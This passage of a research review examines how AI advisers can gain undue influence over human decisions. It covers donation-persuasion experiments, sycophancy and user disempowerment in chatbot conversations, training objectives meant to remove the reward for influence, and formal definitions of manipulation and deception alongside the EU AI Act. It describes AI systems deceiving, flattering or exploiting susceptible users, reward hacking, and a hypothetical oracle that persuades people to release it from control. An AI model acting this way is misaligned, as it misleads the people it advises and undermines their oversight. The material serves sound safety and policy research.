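*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in charitable donations between people advised by an AI, by a human or by nobody, although participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after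 human advice and £30.40 without advice.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Maier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI | Persuade people to donate | Discuss the decision and stay on topic |
| Money at stake | £1 bonus | Chance of £97 |
| Did people know they were talking to an AI? | Researchers didn't say | Researchers told them |
| Effect on donations | +21.3 pence | No significant change |

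The instructions are the most likely explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to use facts about what each donation achieves, a method that had worked in an earlier study, but they gave ChatGPT no target. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70. Human advisers suggested an average of £35.90, so there was little reason for donations to differ between people advised by ChatGPT and people advised by humans. ChatGPT also affirmed what people were planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

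The stakes may also have mattered, since people may give away most of £1 more readily than £20 of a large prize. Participants who received advice in the lottery study had also named an amount before the conversation, which may have made them less willing to change it. The smaller sample is a less likely reason, because an effect as large as Claude's, as a share of the money, would have added about £21 to the average donation, and people who talked to ChatGPT gave slightly less than those without advice.

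The two studies give limited support to the second step of the power argument. People trusted ChatGPT, but it didn't use that trust to influence them, while Claude influenced people it had just met because someone had given it a goal. An adviser's influence therefore depends on its goals as well as on how much people trust it.

Its influence may also fade. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donors a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's effect on policy opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An adviser that wanted lasting influence would need people to keep coming back, so it would have a reason to seek reliance. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make it grow.

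### Users who hand over their judgment

Some people do hand over decisions to AI in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads a user to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that aren't really her own, or to actions that go against her values.

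Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample, but the rate was substantially higher for subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, the assistant gave firm moral verdicts about people who weren't present. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. It also confirmed some users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over time.

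These patterns show users giving up judgment, but they don't establish that the model sought their reliance to use it later. A model that had learned to please people within one conversation would also write the message a user asked for and confirm her suspicions. The rise over time could come from changes in the models, in who uses them, or in what people ask. The 2024 training experiments on user feedback don't establish that models seek reliance for later use either, because their models learned to exploit susceptible users for approval in the current conversation.

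A more direct test would vary what the model stands to gain later. Researchers could give it a goal that depends on a user's future decision, tell it in some conversations that she will return to make that decision and in others that she won't, and compare its advice on an unrelated question. If it flattered her or discouraged her from asking anyone else only when she was going to return, that would be evidence that it sought reliance for later use. But in the two-decision example, the self-interested adviser gives better advice when it expects the decider to return. Researchers would therefore also have to follow the conversations to the later decision, where such an adviser would use the trust it had earned.

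## Training objectives that remove the reward for influence

An experiment like that could show whether an adviser seeks influence, but developers can also look for a training objective that doesn't reward it. When they know the right answers, they can reward correctness instead of approval. That is harder when the result depends on what the decider does with the advice, as when a doctor chooses a treatment. The adviser still gains from influencing the doctor even if developers publish its information policy so that she knows how it behaves.

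### Where influence enters the reward

Suppose a doctor chooses between surgery and medication with an AI's advice, and the developers reward the AI when the patient recovers. The causal diagram is a chain:

advice → doctor's belief → treatment → recovery → reward.

By the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*, this diagram allows an incentive to control the doctor's belief, because the belief lies on a path from the advice to the reward. The formal definition starts from the case where the adviser gives its best advice and the doctor responds normally, then replaces only her belief with the one that some different advice would have given her. If this changes the expected reward, the adviser has an incentive to control her belief.

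The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is, or whether the adviser would act on it by informing the doctor or misleading her. Developers also have to know which arrows exist, although many follow from their own design choices.

*Agent Incentives* applies the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts can change a user's opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks, so the system may gain by making her more predictable. The paper proposes rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences, so that changes in her opinions no longer affect the reward. The model's predictions must exclude the effect of earlier posts on her. The behaviour model that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted would fail a similar test for advisers, because it predicts how people respond to exaggerated confidence and would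 therefore still reward exaggeration.

### Computing the reward from an unchanged belief

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this remedy. It calls part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say which of its states are good and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

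A *path-specific objective* gives no reward for changing the delicate part. The designers pick a default action, such as saying nothing, and work out what state the delicate part would then be in. They calculate the reward for the system's actual action as if the delicate part were still in that state:

score(*a*) = expected reward from action *a*, with the delicate part as it would be after the default action.

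Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. Taking the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. An adviser with such an objective would likewise have no reason to create unwarranted trust, but it could still use trust that already existed.

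### A medical example

Treating the doctor's whole belief as delicate would make the adviser useless. The advice affects the patient's recovery only through what the doctor believes, so the reward would be the same whatever the adviser recommended. The objective would therefore remove the incentive to give correct advice along with the incentive to mislead the doctor.

The designers could instead treat only her trust (how readily she follows a recommendation) as delicate. Suppose, as in the earlier team-accuracy example, that she is right for 70% of patients on her own, while the adviser is right for 80% of adults and 60% of children. She follows half of its recommendations if it words them plainly, 90% if it sounds confident, and 10% if it says it is unsure. The simple formula for team accuracy gives the real results in the next table. The last two columns give the adviser's reward when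 her whole belief is fixed as if she had received no advice, and when only her trust is fixed, at the level for plain wording.

| Patients and advice | Patients treated correctly | Reward, whole belief fixed | Reward, only trust fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, no advice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Adults, plain wording | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Adults, confident wording | 79% | 70% | 75% |
| Children, no advice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
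| Children, plain wording | 65% | 70% | 65% |
| Children, stated doubt | 69% | 70% | 65% |

If only trust is fixed, the adviser still gains from better recommendations, because the reward is calculated as if the doctor follows half of them. But the adviser no longer gains from sounding confident, so the doctor's adult patients may miss the four extra points that confident wording would have given them.

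The adviser also gains nothing by admitting doubt about children, although this would raise the share treated correctly from 65% to 69%. A warning that the advice is unreliable works by lowering the doctor's trust, so the objective gives no reward for it, just as it gives none for a misleading boast. The adviser would do best to say nothing about children. If the hospital required a recommendation for every patient, the adviser would have no reason to say which recommendations were doubtful.

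Designers could treat an accurate statement of doubt as information and only the tone as delicate. But they would then have to decide which wordings inform the doctor and which manipulate her, because the method doesn't determine this. Farquhar and colleagues describe the choice of what to treat as delicate as a complicated ethical one.

The choice of reward also matters. If the designers fixed trust at the level for plain wording but rewarded acceptance instead of recovery, the adviser would score 50% whatever it recommended, so it would have no reason to be accurate.

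### What the designers need to know

The calculation requires an estimate of how the doctor would have responded to the default wording. For one decision, designers can get this estimate by randomly varying the wording between doctors. That isn't enough over several visits, because if the first treatment works, the patient is healthier at the next visit and the doctor also trusts the adviser more. The objective should count the better health but not the effect of the extra trust, and no experiment can produce one without the other. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify effects over more than one step, although designers can calculate them in a simulation or estimate them with further assumptions.

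To fill in the missing state of trust, designers could simulate how it would have developed under a default policy, use a rule for how it usually develops, or keep it at its starting level. All three methods need some measure of trust, which is hard to observe because it is a state of mind.

The method can also fail if the causal diagram is missing an arrow. If patients read the adviser's report and press the doctor to follow it, the adviser can affect her decision through them. Holding the doctor's trust fixed doesn't remove the reward for influencing the patients.

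A model can still influence people after the incentive to do so is removed. In the table, plain and confident wording earn the same reward for adults, so the reward wouldn't train a model out of a confident tone it had learned from its training texts. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful, and say that stability is hard to prove.

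They tested this in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

A related method, *MONA* (2025), addresses influence that builds up over many steps. It rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. An adviser trained this way gets no reward from the later decisions themselves, so it gains nothing by secretly building trust to exploit later. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. *MONA* presents this as trading multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking,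 which is easier to address.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the reward for influence without modelling the reader's beliefs. An *oracle* is an AI that can only answer questions. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control, and knows an answer that would persuade people to release it.

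Their *counterfactual oracle* occasionally has its answer hidden. In those cases, nobody ever reads it, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the outcome and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. One example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A persuasive answer earns it nothing, because persuasion requires a reader.

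*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

This design works well for warnings. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would develop an infection without antibiotics and 10% would with them, and a doctor prescribes antibiotics if the forecast is at least 30%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 40%, so the doctor prescribes them. If the developers instead used squared error to score the forecasts she reads, a forecast of 30% would get the best expected score, because it is just high enough to get the patients treated and infections are easier to predict when they are rare. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about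 AI that maximizes its long-term accuracy, since it could gain by making the world more predictable.

The design works less well when the user wants to know what will happen after she reads the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

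*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes this criticism in general terms: someone who has read the answer is not in the world it describes. But there is usually more than one forecast that would remain true after people read it. For example, if patients persist with physiotherapy when they hear that it probably works, 80% might recover after a forecast of 80% and only 20% after a forecast of 20%. Either forecast would be accurate, so an oracle that chooses between them is choosing how many patients recover.

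Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If an oracle advises doctors and 1% of its answers are hidden, it gets one scored example for every 100 patients, and that patient's doctor has to decide without the oracle's advice. She can't just ask a second oracle, because the first might then forecast what will happen after she reads the second one's answer. Someone also has to observe the outcome to score the hidden answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. If doctors without advice never operate on frail patients, the oracle's forecasts about such operations can't be scored.

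Later designs avoid some of these drawbacks. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the oracle plans using a model of the world in which its answers are hidden, but real users can read all of them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes that, throughout training, developers never use the effects of a model's deployed predictions to train or select that model. The paper also considers whether training could still produce a system with goals of its own that nobody rewarded.

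### Paying an expert whose advice decides what happens

Scoring rules normally assume that the forecast can't affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption fails for advice about a decision, because the forecasts determine which option the decider takes and therefore which outcome anyone can observe.

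*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays him for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

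| What the expert reports | Company's choice | Real chance of profit | Expert's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar 1/3, wind 2/5 (honest) | Wind | 40% | 0 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | Solar | 33% | 2/9 |

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and he has added nothing to the wind forecast. If he lies about wind, the company chooses solar and pays him for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody discovers the lie, because the company never invests in wind. Othman and Sandholm noticed this problem in 2010. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, they proved that if the decider always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can give an expert a strict incentive to be honest.

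Chen and colleagues show that a decider can get honest forecasts about every option only if she takes each one with some probability. She divides the expert's score by the probability she gave to the option she took. For example, if the company takes the less promising option 1% of the time, it multiplies the score for that option by 100. On average, each forecast then counts as much as if the company always tested it. In the energy example, the honest expert still expects 2/9 (about 0.22), while the lie about wind lowers his expected score to about −0.10.

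*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scoring rules of this kind in simulations to train software agents to combine their information for decisions. In a clinic, though, such a rule would require doctors to give some patients a treatment the doctors believe is worse.

### Paying for a recommendation

A decider who won't choose at random can instead ask the expert to recommend one option and forecast only its result, a setup that Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An ordinary scoring rule still gives the expert bad incentives. If one treatment cures half of patients and another never works, an honest forecast scores 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second under the quadratic rule that Chen and colleagues use. The expert therefore recommends the useless treatment, because its outcome is certain.

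Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if payments never reward an expert for recommending a worse option, they can give him strict incentives for honesty only about which option is best and its expected value to the decider. Such payments can't also elicit an honest answer about, say, the chance of a particular side effect. They work like shares in the result. An expert who owns shares wants the decision to go well, and the number he buys as the price rises shows how well he expects it to go.

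One such rule pays the expert *my* − *m*²/2, where *m* is the success rate he states and *y* is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. If the best treatment works 60% of the time, his expected payment is 0.18 if he says so and 0.135 if he says 90%. If he instead recommends a treatment that works 50% of the time and states that rate, his expected payment is only 0.125.

This result assumes that the decider always follows the recommendation. Suppose instead that a doctor accepts a new treatment only if the adviser says it works at least 70% of the time, and otherwise uses an old one that works 40% of the time. If the new treatment really works 60% of the time, the adviser's expected reward is 0.06 if it says so and 0.175 if it says 70%. The patient also benefits from the exaggeration, since the new treatment is better. Shares therefore remove the reward for bad recommendations, but they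 still reward the adviser for persuading the doctor whenever she is too sceptical, because they tie its reward to the patient's outcome.

An adviser with an outside goal needs a further correction. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers an expert who personally prefers some of the decider's options. According to Chen and colleagues, the payments it proposes compensate the expert for the benefit he loses when the decider chooses an option he likes less. A hospital could compensate an adviser for lost commissions this way, but it would have to know their size.

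Competition between experts might also remove the reward for influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that a decider with two or more experts can always choose the best option if she judges each option by its most favourable forecast and the experts' scores add up to a constant. In the energy example, a second expert could then gain by correcting the first one's lie about wind. Two copies of the same model might not compete this way if they had learned to cooperate.

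### Choosing between the proposals

These proposals are mostly unnecessary when the decision doesn't change the correct answer. For example, developers can score an adviser that looks for tumours against biopsy results, provided that biopsies aren't limited to the patients it flags. The proposals matter for questions about what will happen if someone acts.

| Proposal | What it requires | What it costs | How researchers tested it |
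|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A correct diagram and an estimate of belief or trust under default advice | No reward for honest warnings that work through the blocked belief | A simple game and a simulated recommender |
| Counterfactual oracle | Hidden answers whose outcomes a system can score | Some decisions without advice, and forecasts that ignore their readers | A small network forecasting invented profits |
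| Scored forecasts for every option | A decider who sometimes takes each option | Some deliberately worse decisions | Simulated learning agents |
| Shares in the result | A measurable result and a decider who follows the advice | No strict incentive to reveal other details, such as side effects | Mathematical proof only |

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats many remedies for decision scoring, including random choice and compensation, as interchangeable ways to obtain an outcome that the adviser's report doesn't determine. For medical advice, an existing randomized trial might provide such outcomes without doctors having to choose treatments at random. Designers could score an adviser's forecasts against the results of both treatments in the trial, if its patients were similar enough to those in the clinic.

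None of the experiments in the table used a language model. Applying these objectives to a chatbot would be harder, because one reply can contain a forecast, a recommendation, reasons and a reassuring tone. A scoring rule can assess a forecast, but the rest of the reply may still affect whether the user accepts the forecast.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, test a related idea on language models without training them further. They locate the parts of a model's internal activity that control its answer, its caveats and, more weakly, its stated confidence. They then tie the model's report to what it would have reported if its instructions contained no incentive to misreport. They want the report to change in response to real evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige.

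Like a path-specific objective, this replaces one influence with its value in a neutral situation. But it blocks only the effect of incentives on what the model reports, and the report can still affect the reader. An honest report can persuade her too much or too little, and finding out which would require measuring her decisions as well as the model's answers.

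## Definitions of manipulation and the European Union's ban

Designers who want to block only harmful influence need a way to tell manipulation from honest advice. Researchers, philosophers and lawmakers define manipulation differently. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive systems.

### Four elements of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues found that existing definitions of manipulation combine four elements in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each has problems.

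An AI system can learn to manipulate people from its training texts even if it has no incentive to influence them, and a system that has such an incentive may never act on it.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A definition of manipulation that didn't require intent would include accidents, such as a system misleading someone once while trying out random actions. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Several proposed tests depend on what the system expects and values, which is hard to find out for a language model.

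*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence she knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. It is harder to say what she must be unaware of for the influence to be covert. She may know that software chooses her news but not what its developers rewarded it for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires the objective itself to be hidden from her.

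For *harm*, Carroll and colleagues cite a test by Richens and others, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. To apply the test, one must estimate what would have happened otherwise and judge which changes in a person are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, even though the program would be useless if it didn't influence them.

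### Giving reasons or bypassing judgement

Many philosophers define manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons that she can examine and reject, whereas manipulation, on one common account, bypasses her reasoning. Other accounts describe manipulation as trickery or pressure.

The distinction matters most for a *nudge*, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing economic incentives. For example, many more people register as organ donors when the form makes donation the default, partly because changing a default takes effort. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known defenders of nudging, argue that it can help people while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that nudges that exploit flaws in reasoning reduce people's control over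 their own deliberation, even if every option stays open.

Some cases are hard to classify. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking may give a smoker no new information, yet they aren't clearly manipulative. True statements can also manipulate, as when someone who wants to stop a friend from flying tells her about recent plane crashes.

### A formal definition of deception

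Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Ward and colleagues defined it in 2023 purely by behaviour, so the definition can apply to a system whose reasoning nobody can observe. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, one agent deceives another about a claim if

1. it intentionally causes the other's decision,
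2. the other falsely believes the claim, and
3. it does not believe the claim itself.

An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. It *intends* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. Roughly, this means that if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose a different policy.

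In the paper's example, a defender is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gains 2 if the attacker holds back. It also gains 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker's best policy is to attack only if the defender retreats.

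A weak defender gets 1 if it honestly retreats and 2 if it defends. A defender that always defends therefore averages 2.9, compared with 2.8 for an honest one. When a weak defender defends, all three conditions hold. The attacker holds back as if it had seen a strong opponent, the defender doesn't believe itself to be strong, and the defender would have retreated if the attacker were never going to attack.

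A program can check these conditions automatically. Sahbane and colleagues used such a check during training to reject deceptive policies. In another game, where the agent could earn reward only by influencing someone else's choice, an agent trained with the check learned the best honest policy. An agent trained with a path-specific objective learned nothing, because the objective blocked honest influence too. The check tries every possible situation, so it may be impractical outside very small games.

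### What Article 5 bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
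4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain each condition but don't bind courts. The ban covers companies that supply a system and organisations that use it. It doesn't cover research and development before a product reaches the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions.

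Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulative techniques are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

The European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people even if no one intended it, although the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require a human purpose. A system might learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation earns approval from human raters. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on training data, and Ward and colleagues on systems that learn to deceive because it improves their performance. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot's accidental false statements may also fall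 outside it, especially if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

The ban can apply because of an AI system's objective or, if there is none, its effect alone. The objective can be the provider's, the user organisation's or the system's own. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider intended no harm.

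Authorities normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. When a system tailors its influence, they may also consider the effect on specific individuals. That option would matter for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which singled out susceptible users.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen it, and whether the provider tried to prevent it. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually don't count, while serious injuries do. A system can therefore be manipulative by every definition above and still be legal under this article, although consumer or data protection law may forbid it.

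The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent, accurate and respectful of people's autonomy. A language-learning program may even be allowed to use subliminal techniques if it tells users about them and they freely agree. The Act's preamble also mentions nudging. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 29*, AI can deceive people by nudging them into decisions in a way that "subverts and impairs their autonomy". This is closer to Hausman and Welch's concern than to Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging, but a nudge is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all four conditions.

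### What Article 14 requires

The Act sets separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

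They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls *automation bias*. The article specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act.

Awareness alone may not prevent overreliance, since many students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an AI they had rated as unreliable. Article 14 also doesn't mention what a system is optimized for, so a provider could train an adviser to get its advice accepted and add a warning about automation bias.

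### What applies in October 2026

The ban on harmful manipulation is in force, but most of the rules for high-risk systems are not. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by 12 months for systems in products that other EU laws regulate, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amending law left in place the rules that already applied.

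| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in regulated products, Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million.

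Sources disagree about when authorities could begin to enforce the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says the enforcement rules apply only from 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced action under it. In May 2026, EU countries were still designating the authorities responsible for enforcement.

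### Two advisers under the definitions and the ban

The definitions and the law differ on two advisers described earlier. One displays exaggerated confidence to make people more accurate, and the other is a code assistant rewarded when programmers accept its suggestions. No authority is known to have ruled on either kind of product, so the last two rows of the table are legal analysis rather than settled law.

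| Test | Exaggerated confidence | Code assistant rewarded for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | The designers', when they fit the exaggeration | Hard to establish |
| Covertness | Yes, unless designers tell users | Partial, since users see the code but may not know the reward |
| Harm | Fewer mistakes on average, but some new ones | Depends on faults that users miss |
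| Formal deception | Yes, about how sure the adviser is | Possible, about whether the code is correct |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Possible where mistakes are seriously harmful | Unlikely for most code |
| Article 14, once it applies | Probable conflict | Probably not covered |

Suppose an adviser is 55% sure of its answer but displays 77%, and the decider switches to that answer. She acts as though the adviser were 77% sure, and would have kept her own answer if it had displayed 55%. The designers know the real figure and raised it to change her choice, so by the formal definition they deceive her about the adviser's certainty, even when switching makes her right. They don't deceive her about which answer the adviser favours, because the display never changes that. If she learns to read 77% as 55%, as people might after enough feedback, the deception ends because she no longer has a false belief.

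*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives a different result because its definition of manipulation requires a hidden objective. The designers hide their method, but their objective is the right answer, which the decider also wants, so the exaggeration is arguably not manipulation under this definition.

Whether the code assistant is deceptive depends largely on what counts as not believing a claim. Suppose a programmer accepts tidy code because she thinks it is correct, but it has a hidden fault. If the assistant has learned to write whatever she will accept, it would write the same code whether or not the code was correct, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe the code is correct. If it also writes this way in order to win acceptance, it meets the formal definition of deception. But Carroll and colleagues say there is broad agreement that a deceiver must think the claim is false.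 An assistant that is indifferent to whether its code works doesn't meet that requirement.

Under Article 5, the exaggerated score probably counts as a deceptive technique, since it presents misleading information to influence a decision. A good purpose is not a defence by itself. The Commission says that persuasion is transparent and aligns the interests of both sides. This adviser aligns those interests but isn't transparent.

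The harm condition is harder to apply. Exaggerated confidence about the period of a painting is unlikely to harm anyone seriously. But if a medical adviser's exaggeration corrects 80 out of 1,000 treatment decisions and turns 30 correct ones into mistakes, there are 50 fewer mistakes overall, yet 30 patients receive worse treatment. Under Richens's test, those patients are harmed if the exaggeration left them worse off on balance. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention weighing harm to some people against benefits to others, so an authority could find significant harm to the 30. It could also decide that the ban doesn't apply, because the Commission advises authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

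The designers could reduce their legal risk by telling users that the numbers are exaggerated and asking for their consent. But users who know this may discount the numbers, which would remove the benefit.

Article 14 may do more to prevent exaggerated scores, because it doesn't require proof of significant harm in each case. A loan officer who sees 77% when the evidence supports only 55% can't interpret the output correctly. From December 2027, a credit-assessment system that displayed such scores would probably violate Article 14 even if it made loan officers more accurate.

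Rewarding the code assistant when programmers accept its suggestions isn't itself a manipulative technique. An authority would need evidence that the assistant had learned to mislead programmers, for instance by writing code that hides its faults. It would also have to show that this appreciably impaired their ability to decide, which is harder because programmers can usually read and test the code. A bug in an ordinary website is unlikely to cause significant harm, but a fault in insulin pump software could. The authority would still have to link the injury to the misleading suggestion and consider whether the provider could have foreseen it.
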